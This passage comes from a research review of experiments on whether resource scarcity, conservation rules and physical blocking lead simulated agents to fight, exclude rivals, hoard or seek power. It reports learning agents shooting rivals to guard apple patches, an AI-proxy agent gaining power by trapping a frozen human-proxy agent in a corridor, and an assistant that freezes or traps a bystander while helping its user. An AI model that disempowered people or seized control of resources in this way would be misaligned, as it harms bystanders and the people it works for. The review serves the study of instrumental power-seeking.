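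In a separate test, Papadopoulos and Guichard selected rules by how much mass their creatures had after 1,000 steps of harsh decay, and got fast creatures that multiplied readily. Gathering mass was the goal the experimenters had set, so it wasn't instrumental.

### When energy comes from nowhere

Designers can also break conservation by accident. A simple way to simulate movement is to calculate an object's next position and speed from its present ones. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², where ω is the natural frequency and *h* is the step length. If ω*h* is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and doubles after about 70 steps, although no outside force has acted on the weight.

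Evolution could exploit such an error. If creatures were selected for how far they travelled, one with a vibrating limb might beat one that walked efficiently. Taylor attributes much of the success of Karl Sims's evolved three-dimensional creatures to physics accurate enough that objects moved realistically when forces acted on them.

Errors in a world's energy accounting can have the same effect. In Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger created in the 1990s, agents with inherited neural networks move around a flat world, collect energy, fight and mate. The designer of any world with eating, attacking and mating has to decide where a newborn's energy comes from. Suppose a newborn holds 20 units, and an adult spends 2 units to kill it and recovers 16 by eating it. If the parents supplied the 20 units, they lose 6 overall by eating their young. If the newborn's energy came from nothing, they gain 14,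 and breeding becomes a way to produce food.

Selection could produce this behavior without foresight. It is harder to say whether the behavior would make agents compete more or less. Agents that can feed themselves by breeding have less reason to fight over food, just as the agent in the Bit Universe had no reason to burn the neglected region once energy was free and unlimited. But if each birth needs a mate, mates may become the scarce resource, and agents might fight over them instead.

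Loopholes can remain even when a simulation conserves mass. MaCE conserves mass exactly, but its rule spreads a thin haze of matter across the grid, and this haze could absorb food without forming a creature. Papadopoulos and Guichard therefore set a minimum density for eating. This sometimes failed, because haze that responded to food could gather until it reached that density.

### Would these measures register a takeover?

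Even if conservation raises evolutionary activity, it does not necessarily encourage power-seeking. Suppose one type grows from 10 to 100 per cent of a population in nine equal steps and then stays at 100 per cent permanently. Under Hickinbotham and colleagues' measure, its rise adds 0.09 and its permanent control adds nothing. In another population, two types alternate between 40 and 60 per cent, swapping places at every step. The rising type adds 0.04 each time, so this population's total exceeds the first's after three steps. A world that one type controls permanently would therefore score far below one where the lead keeps changing.

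In the basic version of Flow-Lenia, a creature can grow only by converting another, so growth at a rival's expense doesn't reveal a tendency to take from others when there is an alternative. The food version offers an alternative, so the share of a creature's growth that came from rivals while food was within reach would be more informative.

The case that conservation affects power-seeking therefore rests mostly on Taylor's argument that rivals become worth eating when they are made of something an agent needs and can't create. Conservation clearly helps patterns survive in Lenia, and the supply of materials changes how fast Stringmol evolves. But parasites spread in Tierra without conserved matter, and the organisms in Substrate's faulty version had nothing to compete for even though every packet was conserved. To predict whether agents will take from each other, it seems more useful to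 know what they lack, whether others have it and whether the rules let them take it than to know whether the total amount is fixed.

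## Does scarcity teach agents to fight, exclude or hoard? Evidence from multi-agent learning

Learning agents allow a more direct test than evolving programs, because a designer can reward them only for food and see whether they start to attack each other. The best-known games of this kind work like the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, in which agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival but earn no reward for a hit. Agents that learn to shoot therefore probably do so because it gets them more apples, and the physics of the world determines how many more.

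### What is it worth to remove a rival?

Suppose two agents share a patch. Each can pick at most 0.5 apples per step. New apples appear at a steady rate whatever the agents do, and the agents split them evenly. One agent can remove the other from play for 25 steps by spending five steps chasing and aiming, during which it picks nothing.

If one apple grows per step, both agents already pick as fast as they can, so an attacker would gain nothing by removing its rival and would lose 2.5 apples while aiming. If only half an apple grows per step, each agent gets 0.25 per step and spends half its time waiting. With its rival removed, the attacker could pick 0.5 per step, or 6.25 extra apples over the time-out.

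| Apples growing per step | Attacker gains | Attacker gives up while aiming | Net gain | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 12.5 |

In general, if *S* apples grow per step and an agent can pick at most *c*, the attacker gains min(*c*, *S*) − min(*c*, *S*/2) for each step its rival is out, and gives up min(*c*, *S*/2) for each step of aiming. The gain per step is largest when there is exactly enough food for one agent, and it shrinks when there is less food to take. When there is more food than one agent can pick, the victim loses more than the attacker gains, and above about 0.83 apples per step the attacker gives up more by aiming than it gains from the attack. If aiming took ten steps instead of five, that limit would fall to about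 0.71.

The payoff from attacking also depends on the agent's patience, because the attacker gives up apples first and collects the extra ones later. At 0.8 apples per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 still gains about 0.15 discounted apples by attacking, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 loses about 1.1.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, ran a similar experiment with two learning agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple reappears a fixed time after an agent picks it, however many others are left, so the agents can't permanently deplete the supply. An agent can temporarily remove its rival from the game by hitting it twice with the beam. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed agent stayed out. They measured aggression as the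 number of times an agent fired the beam, divided by the time both agents were in play.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less often where apples were plentiful and time-outs short. The differences appeared early, and later changes in the rate of fire were almost always increases. Leibo and colleagues describe a longer time-out as a higher cost of conflict. It harms the victim, but it also makes each successful attack more valuable, so one would expect agents that attack for gain to fire more when time-outs are long.

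They then matched agents trained in scarce worlds with long time-outs against agents trained in plentiful worlds with short ones. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that both shoot tend to take turns being timed out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never shoots does not get.

More patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) fired more, except where apples were very plentiful (the bottom row of the table above). There, apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, so even patient agents didn't learn to attack. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, a harder skill to learn than picking apples. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, probably because the extra experience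 helped them learn to dodge.

Larger networks made agents more cooperative in the second game, Wolfpack. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward. Each wolf's reward is higher if both are there, to reflect the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Wolves hunted together more often when the researchers increased this bonus or the distance. Some pairs learned to meet before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Hunting together was the harder skill in this game, and larger networks were better at learning it. So whether larger networks increased or reduced conflict depended on whether fighting or cooperating was harder to learn.

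The number of agents also affects how scarce food is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) tests programs written by language models in a recent version of Gathering, where apples grow in about 120 places, each on a 25-step timer. Together, these places supply up to about 4.8 apples per step. If an agent can pick at most one apple per step, four agents could all pick at full speed, and removing one would not help the others collect more. Ten agents could pick apples faster than they regrow, so food would be scarce.

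### A stock that can collapse

In the common-pool game of Perolat and colleagues, agents can permanently deplete the apples. An empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of refilling on each step if at least five apples are within two cells of it. The chance falls to 5 per cent with three or four apples, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. If a rival eats three of the five apples near an empty spot, the spot's average refill time rises from 10 steps to about 100. Removing that rival for 25 steps can therefore save the attacker many more apples than the rival would have eaten.

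An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, agents wandered and ate the apples they came across. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. In the second, they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map by about the middle of each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

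From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and ended slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to shoot each other, not to eat less. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, and later when they were increasingly plentiful. Agents that were out of the game couldn't eat, so the stock lasted. In a control experiment without the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game, also concludes that the harvest lasts because agents exclude competitors, not because they restrain themselves.

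Fighting therefore helped the group only up to a point. The group collected the most apples when seven of its members didn't use the beam. But late in training, an agent collected more by using the beam whatever the others did, so self-interest led all of them to use it. Keeping some agents out of play protects the apples, but if everyone fights, the agents probably spend too much time aiming and waiting to return.

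Agents without a beam can fail in the same way even if they can reason about the problem. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that every team of language-model agents eventually exhausted a similar orchard with hidden regrowth rules.

### Walls and defensible patches

Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. Though rewarded only for apples, that agent learned to take over a small territory, keep the others out and harvest it without exhausting it. The other eleven roamed over more of the map, stripped most of it and collected fewer apples each. The armed agent had reason to leave some apples unpicked because it would probably be the one to eat what grew back.

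To test whether this depended on unequal weapons, the researchers armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. Three of their maps had apples in the same places. Each walled region had one entrance in the first map and three in the second, and the third map had no walls. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so two agents that collect 5 apples each score 1, and two that collect 9 and 1 score 0.6.

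Rewards were less equal where regions had a single entrance. On one such map, an agent that learned early to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time, although the others eventually caught up. A fourth map also had single entrances, but apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster. There, the early leader kept its advantage throughout training. Learning early gave no such advantage on the maps with three entrances or no walls. All the maps except the fourth had identical apples, so the differences among those three came from how easily one agent could keep the others out, not from scarcity.

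*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) also models agents that exclude others, but each agent starts with one of three fixed strategies: attack nobody, attack only neighbours from other groups, or attack any neighbour. The model can therefore show which strategy spreads, whereas agents in the common-pool game had to learn exclusion from scratch.

Defensible patches can also make selfish agents better at conserving. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of test games, including three versions of the common-pool game for sixteen agents. The table gives the average number of apples per agent for V-MPO, one of the three learning algorithms tested. Selfish agents were rewarded for their own apples, and group-rewarded agents for the group's average.

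| Map | Selfish | Group-rewarded | Moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Rooms that one agent can defend | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Rooms that take two agents to defend | 21.1 | 45.3 | 0.2 |

In the open field, selfish agents did worse than random ones because they learned to strip the field of apples. In rooms that one agent could defend, selfish agents did far better than group-rewarded agents. The other two algorithms showed the same reversal between these maps. When a room had two entrances, an agent could keep others out only by trusting a partner to guard the second entrance and not to overharvest. Selfish agents mostly failed to learn this. The high average in the second row could still hide a lot of inequality, because it doesn't show how many agents ended up without a room.

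### Land that agents can claim or destroy

Two other Melting Pot games, called Territory, involve land instead of apples. Nine agents claim resources by touching them or by firing a special beam. After 100 steps, a claimed resource starts giving its owner a point with probability 0.01 on each step. A resource claimed at the start of a 1,000-step episode therefore yields about 9 points on average.

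Agents also have a weapon. One hit removes an agent for the rest of the episode and frees everything it has claimed. Two hits on a resource destroy it permanently. Resources act as walls, so an agent may have to destroy some of them to invade.

These rules make an early conquest valuable. If an agent removes a rival with ten resources at step 200 and immediately claims them, it can expect 70 more points by the end. If it had to destroy two of its own working resources to get in, it would lose about 16 of those points, for a net gain of 54, provided nobody attacked it in the meantime. The same ten resources would be worth only 5 points at step 850 and nothing in the last 100 steps. In Gathering, by contrast, a tagged agent always comes back, so an attacker has to keep attacking.

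In the version where each agent starts in its own room, groups trained with the A3C algorithm averaged 236 points per agent. That is as much as each would get from holding 26 resources almost from the start, so most of them probably avoided fighting even though they had an incentive to attack. Groups trained with V-MPO averaged only 54 under the same physics. When the researchers rewarded V-MPO agents for the group's score instead of their own, the average rose to 233. V-MPO agents could evidently learn to claim land, so conflict may explain why the selfish ones scored so much lower. But group rewards lowered V-MPO's average in the open version of the game, from 63 to 23, and the scores alone don't show how often agents attacked.

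Neighbours can make an agent aggressive without any change in the physics. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rewarded some agents only for holding territory, but trained them alongside others that got extra reward for aggression. The first group became fairly aggressive too. An A3C agent from a peaceful group averaged 27 points when placed among eight of these aggressors. An agent trained alongside them averaged 273, more than the agents in peaceful groups. The aggressors often removed each other, and a good strategy was to wait for a fight and then take the empty land. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a bot trained in the same way for another version of Territory. The bot often invaded its neighbours and took their resources.

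### Growing food when wild food runs short

Agents short of food can also produce more of it. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a world with three plants. One grows wild and needs no care. The second is a crop that can be worth much more, and the third is a weed that crowds out the crop and has no food value. Agents can harvest plants and carry seeds and water, but they have no weapon for removing each other.

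By the paper's formula, a fully grown crop that nobody has watered gives a reward of 0.5, half as much as a wild plant. Each step that its ground stays watered that season adds 0.5, so ten steps bring the reward to 5.5. Farming therefore gives a large reward only after a good deal of work. The world alternates between summer and winter, each 20 steps long, and the crop has to regrow from seed every year. A reward one year (40 steps) away keeps 96 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.999 but only 1.5 per cent at 0.9.

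Hamon and colleagues varied how fast the wild plant grew and how much agents valued later rewards. Agents learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and they were patient. They removed weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and moved around less. Impatient agents kept searching for wild plants even when there were hardly any. Patient agents with plenty of wild food also kept foraging, although farming could have brought them more reward. Hamon and colleagues think foraging worked well enough that trial and error rarely led these agents to farming.

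Whether the agents farmed or foraged depended on the past food supply as well as the current one. When the researchers slowly reduced the wild plant's growth during training, agents switched to farming. When the researchers restored the earlier growth level, the agents didn't switch back. In a simplified mathematical model without learning, farmers do return to foraging, but only after wild food becomes more plentiful than it was when they gave foraging up.

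Farming rarely appeared in groups of more than about five agents, because some agents ate the crops without doing any of the work. Keeping agents in the same places between episodes raised this limit to about ten. The limit disappeared when successful agents could reproduce and pass on their policies, and farming populations then grew to the maximum of 32 that the researchers allowed. In the common-pool game, walls had prevented overharvesting by letting an agent keep the benefit of its own restraint. Inheritance had a similar effect on farming, because the descendants of good farmers were more likely to live among other farmers.

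### Storage, trade and theft

None of the apple games can test for hoarding, because an agent scores as soon as it picks an apple and has nothing to store. Hamon and colleagues' agents can carry seeds and water but can't store harvested food, even though storage would have been useful in a world with winters.

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents can carry food around a grid where fruit grows on one side and greens on the other. On every step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it is carrying. It gets a reward of 1 if it eats both kinds but only 0.1 if it eats one. Five units of fruit alone last 50 steps and bring a total reward of 5. If the agent swaps half the fruit for 2.5 units of greens, the food lasts only 25 steps but brings a total reward of 25. Beyond a certain point, collecting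 more of the same food is worth much less than finding a trading partner.

The agents had no trading action and could only pick up food and put it down. Over about 55,000 rounds of training, they learned to trade by each dropping half a unit and then swapping places. This depended on a rule unrelated to food, under which agents lost reward in the dark. They therefore spent each night around a campfire with little else to do. When Garbus and Pollack weakened this pressure to come together, reciprocal trade didn't develop.

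Agents also stole food. They had no action for stealing, but any agent could pick up food from the ground. Agents learned to stop their trading partners from cheating them, but a third agent sometimes took the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft among animals, where an owner lets others take food because it isn't worth defending.

Rules for exchange had a similar influence in an earlier game with apple and banana farmers, described in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to Garbus and Pollack, agents that could drop and pick up fruit learned not to give any away, so the designers added a system that carried out agreed trades. Agents then learned to barter, and prices changed with supply and demand. On maps with apples and bananas on opposite sides, some agents became merchants, buying fruit where its price was low and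 selling it where its price was high. The local shortages gave agents a reason to trade, but only because the rules made exchange safe.

### Is conflict worst when food is scarcest?

In Gathering, agents fired more as apples became scarcer. But in the worked example, an attack gained most when there was enough food for one agent, and less when there was almost none. Both can be true because Leibo and colleagues counted shots, not the apples that victims lost. With 0.1 apples growing per step, each agent gets one every 20 steps and needs only two steps to pick it, so it can spend the rest of the time shooting and give up almost no food. The number of shots could therefore be highest when there is the least food to gain.

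The example also leaves out hunger. Agents in Gathering and the common-pool game don't need food to survive, so every apple is worth the same to them. If they could starve, a few apples could determine whether they survived, and fighting might be most valuable when food was scarcest. But if attacks used energy, hungry agents might be unable to fight, which is how scarcity protected non-thieves in Requejo and Camacho's model.

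Scarcity can also favour agents that stay put and save food. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), a population of evolving agents began with plenty of food, and those that moved around a lot did well. As food ran low, more agents stayed near one patch. Some left part of it uneaten, so it kept regrowing, which benefited both them and the offspring that inherited the patch. The agents that moved around survived alongside those that stayed.

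So conflict doesn't rise steadily with scarcity in every world. The effect of scarcity depends on whether an attacker can use what its victim leaves, how much time or energy an attack takes, and whether agents can get more food another way. Most of these studies changed the food supply or the means of attack, but not both. Leibo and colleagues varied both in Gathering, but their game offered no way to grow, store or trade food.

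### Control, or only more apples?

The agent that held a territory in the common-pool game is the clearest case here of an agent learning to control others without any reward for doing so. It spent time keeping rivals away when it could have been picking apples, and it harvested more as a result. Exclusion was an instrumental goal in Omohundro and Bostrom's sense. But it was limited to one patch and one kind of food, and the researchers had given that agent the only weapon.

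It is harder to tell whether agents came to value exclusion beyond the apples it brought them. Shooting spread from scarce to more plentiful conditions, which could be a sign of this if agents had generalised a habit they learned under scarcity. But because of how apples regrow in that game, removing a rival while they are still plentiful also protects the stock, so shooting early may simply have been the better strategy. In Gathering, agents trained with very plentiful apples didn't learn to attack, but they had never experienced scarcity. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show whether an agent that had learned to fight over food would stop once there was enough for everyone.

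## Does the ability to block one another put agents in conflict?

The agents that learned to guard apple patches all wanted the same food. Agents that want unrelated things, in a world where nothing runs out, might still get in each other's way because two bodies can't occupy the same place. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested this by comparing two versions of a maze, one where agents can pass through each other and one where they can't. They calculated POWER for both agents in each version. This is one of the few experiments to change a single physical rule and measure power directly. When the agents couldn't pass through each other, the interests of short-sighted agents were less opposed and those of far-sighted agents were more opposed.

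### A fast learner and a frozen one

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent that follows its best policy. With two agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the other does, and there may be several pairs of policies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. Harris and simonsdsuo avoid this problem by letting their agents learn one after the other. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos had already worked on extending the measure to several agents.

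Agent H, which stands for a human, learns first. For each of many random reward functions, it finds its best policy in a world where the other agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze these policies and let Agent A, which stands for a powerful AI, find its best policies against them. They assume that such an AI would learn so much faster than people that people's behavior would barely change while it learned.

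A's POWER in a state is the average discounted reward its policies earn from that state, scaled as in the single-agent formula. H's POWER is the same average for its frozen policies, which may no longer be the best once A has adapted to them, so a human who could also adapt might earn more.

A state in this world is a pair of positions, one for each agent. In the main experiments, each agent gets its own random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, so the two agents' rewards are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo measure the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have more POWER in states where the other has less.

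On a three-by-three grid with 81 states, where the agents could pass through each other, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. The correlation rose to zero when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2, and to 1 when their rewards were identical.

### Conflict without contact

Agents with unrelated goals can have opposed interests even when they can't touch each other, because the rewards depend on both agents' positions. When A moves, all the rewards that H can reach change.

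Suppose both agents care only about the next step, and H has two possible moves. If A can't move, H can pick the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. If A also has two moves, each of H's moves could lead to either of two rewards, depending on what A does, so H can only choose the move with the better average. But A knows H's frozen policy, so it can predict H's move and pick the better of its own two options.

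| | H's expected reward | A's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot move | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A has two moves | 0.62 | 0.67 |

So giving A another option helps A and hurts H. A could also plan around H's moves wherever the two started, which may be why A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, H would expect 0.67 in both rows, and the correlation across all the states of a maze without contact would be exactly zero. The negative figures for agents that can pass through each other therefore come entirely from giving each agent goals about where the other stands. The unread blog example had a similar problem, because the theory's prediction depended on goals that few designers would set. The effect of adding contact is more informative, though it is also measured on agents with these unusual goals.

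### One rule with opposite effects

The maze has 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid. Two agents that can pass through each other have 31 × 31 = 961 possible states. Under the no-overlap rule, each agent blocks the other from its cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation for two discount factors.

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
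|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

According to *Summary of the sequence*, the first part of the same series, a short-sighted agent alone in this maze has the most POWER at junctions, where it has the most immediate choices. A far-sighted agent has the most near the centre, where it can reach every part of the maze fairly quickly.

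For the short-sighted pair, Harris and simonsdsuo compare two states in which H stands in the same cell and A is either right beside H in a corridor or at a junction. When the agents could pass through each other, H had more POWER with A in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because A had fewer options there. Under the no-overlap rule, A blocked one of H's moves from the corridor, and H had slightly more POWER with A at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

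A also has less POWER when the two are side by side, so adjacent positions are bad for both agents, which makes their interests less opposed overall. The correlation compares the value of positions. It doesn't show how often the agents moved apart, though Harris and simonsdsuo describe them as collaborating to avoid each other. A weaker negative correlation also doesn't mean that either agent is better off, since H lost POWER in both example states when the rule was added.

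Under the no-overlap rule, the correlation is the same for the short-sighted and far-sighted pairs, but the patterns behind it differ. Both short-sighted agents did worse when they were close together. For the far-sighted pair, the rule created positions that were very good for A and very bad for H.

### Trapping the other agent in a corridor

The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right. In the case Harris and simonsdsuo examine most closely, A is two steps from a cell where it could block the exit. H has much less POWER in the two cells where A could shut it in than in nearby cells. A's POWER is highest when H is in those two cells.

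To keep H in the corridor, A has to stay at the entrance, which limits A's own movement. Harris pointed out in the discussion of *Summary of the sequence* that A has more POWER when it keeps its options open than when it is actually blocking H. A benefits from being able to set the trap if its goal turns out to call for it, so high POWER in these states doesn't mean that A would trap H under most goals.

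Whether a trap is worth setting depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose A can earn 0.7 per step where it is, or spend *n* steps earning 0.5 while it sets up a trap that will then bring in 0.9 per step forever. The trap is worth setting only if γⁿ is at least 0.5, where γ is A's discount factor. If the trap takes two steps to set up, γ must be above about 0.71, and if it takes ten, above about 0.93. With a discount factor of 0.1, the trap isn't worth setting however few steps it takes.

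Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above 0.9. A single goal has a sharp threshold, as in the calculation, but POWER averages over many goals with different thresholds, so one might expect a smoother change. They mention the sudden onset only as an informal observation, without data.

A can gain from holding H in place even when their goals are unrelated, and this again seems to be because A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. A may have a favourite pair of positions that it can't keep while H is free to walk away, and trapping H lets A control both. An agent that only wanted to stand in a particular cell would have no use for a trap unless H was likely to get in its way.

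H is also easier to trap because its policies are frozen. H learned them while A was moving at random, and a random walker soon wanders away from a corridor entrance, so H had little reason to learn that a blocked exit might stay blocked. Harris and simonsdsuo report that, in early tests, A's behaviour during H's training affected the results fairly strongly.

### How far does one maze generalise?

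The program calculated these agents' best policies from a complete description of the maze instead of letting them discover the trap by trial and error. The results therefore concern what would be useful to an optimal agent, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The maze contains nothing that an agent can eat, store or use up, so the experiment can show how a contact rule changes the value of a position, but not whether blocking becomes more or less attractive when food is scarce.

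The reversal comes from one maze with one way of drawing rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments but present only a handful in detail, and they say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They suggest trying sparser rewards, in which a few states are worth far more than the rest, and more realistic kinds of contact.

Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code as POWERplay. It can reproduce every figure in the series, and the company expected a capable student to start doing so within an hour. No independent group seems to have published a replication. Rerunning the code would mainly check the calculations. It would be more useful to generate many random mazes and tie each agent's reward to its own cell. The correlation without contact would then be zero, and almost any conflict under the no-overlap rule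 would be due to the rule.

### Does contact always set agents against each other?

Researchers have also studied contact between agents using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices can influence its future. *Empowerment* (2013) reports that when several agents each try to maximise their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the situation. In some situations one agent can gain only if another loses, while in others selfish behaviour leaves every agent with high empowerment.

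*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) varied how much two agents obstructed each other. The agents moved around an eight-by-eight grid with wraparound edges, and larger bodies collided more often. Empowerment rose with body size, then fell once the agents were so large that they could hardly move. But the rise partly reflects how Capdepuy and colleagues measured empowerment. They averaged over all starting positions, so without collisions, knowing an agent's move wouldn't help predict where it ended up. Collisions gave each move a detectable effect, though this doesn't mean they helped the agents reach their goals.

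Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, found both conflict and cooperation between two agents controlling pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own pendulum. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and keep it there, holding the weaker agent's pendulum down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, but each agent generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair.

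Each pendulum's empowerment concerned only its own angle, so this conflict didn't depend on goals about the other agent's position. This is some evidence that blocking can matter without the unusual rewards in the maze experiments. It isn't evidence of an instrumental goal, though, because Shah and colleagues had set the agents to maximise empowerment for its own sake. When they made the stronger agent maximise its partner's empowerment instead, it used the same tendon to help the partner stand upright in many cases where the partner would otherwise have been too weak.

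### Blocking a bystander

Trained agents can also learn to obstruct someone they have no reason to harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

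They varied what the assistant could physically do, testing 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. They also compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that worked out the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
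| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference when the assistant could move only neighbouring boxes, but a very large one when it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so its calculation already allowed for those movements.

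The 27 per cent may look better than it should because it comes from a comparison with a random assistant, which will sometimes freeze the bystander by chance. An assistant that rarely uses this ability can easily do better. The 96 per cent is high even though it comes from the same easy comparison.

In one layout, an assistant that could push and pull boxes trapped the bystander by building a narrow passage and standing in it, much as Agent A could stand at the entrance to the corridor. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user.

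Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant maximising only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly lowered the users' rewards.

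## Do agents in open-ended worlds learn to gather resources, and does the habit carry over?

Yang and colleagues tested assistants on 25-cell grids with nothing to eat or store. Larger worlds have materials to mine, tools to make and enemies to avoid, so agents there have more uses for supplies. Some agents in these worlds gather resources or take control of objects without being rewarded for it. At least one kept gathering a resource after it was no longer scarce.

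### Maximising empowerment in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Players collect wood and stone, make tools, eat, drink, sleep and fight, and the game records 22 achievements. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in a fast version of Crafter, replacing the game's own rewards with a reward only for empowerment.

Empowerment is easy to calculate in a small world. In an example from Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in the central cell of a grid has four moves that lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Crafter has far too many possible outcomes for this calculation, so Ji and colleagues count *skills*, which are whole ways of behaving. A state is empowering if the agent can carry out many skills from there with clearly different results. Eight skills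 with eight distinct results give 3 bits, but if four of the skills lead to one result and four to another, they give only 1 bit.

Each round of training in Crafter works roughly as follows:

1. One policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps and tries to reach an empowering state.
2. The program picks a skill at random, and a second policy carries it out for the next 900 steps.
3. A neural network learns to guess the skill from the state where it started and a state the agent reached later.
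4. The second policy earns reward when the network can identify its skill, so it learns skills with different results.
5. The program estimates how well the second policy would do from each state, averaged over eight random skills. This is the estimate of the state's empowerment, and the first policy earns it as reward.

After a billion training steps, the agents reached 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents trained without game rewards. In one episode, the first policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing empowerment and then spending it.

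Early in training, an agent also built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables, which kept enemies out. Agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Staying alive is useful for empowerment because a dead agent controls nothing. Agents that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for survival also learned to survive, but they didn't learn the more complex crafting. The achievement counts are averages over five runs, but the pictures of gathering, shelter and survival each come from a single training run, so they show what such agents can learn.

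### How much of the gathering is built in?

These agents pursued empowerment as a final goal. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the twelve features of the agent's inventory, so the agent was rewarded for controlling what it carried and had an obvious reason to pick things up. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would also have skills for damaging it.

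Suppose an agent can use up or discard its materials one piece at a time and can't find any more. If it carries seven pieces of wood, it can end up with any number from zero to seven. That makes eight possible inventories, or 3 bits. The table compares this with other ways to fill the bag.

| What the agent carries | Inventories it can end up with | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wood | 8 | 3.0 |
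| 15 wood | 16 | 4.0 |
| 4 wood and 3 stone | 20 | 4.3 |
| One each of seven materials | 128 | 7.0 |

Variety is worth much more than quantity here, which fits Ji and colleagues' report that their agents gathered many different materials. Crafter also caps each material at nine pieces, so wood alone can never be worth more than about 3.3 bits. An agent like this has good reason to collect a little of every material but no reason to stockpile one without limit.

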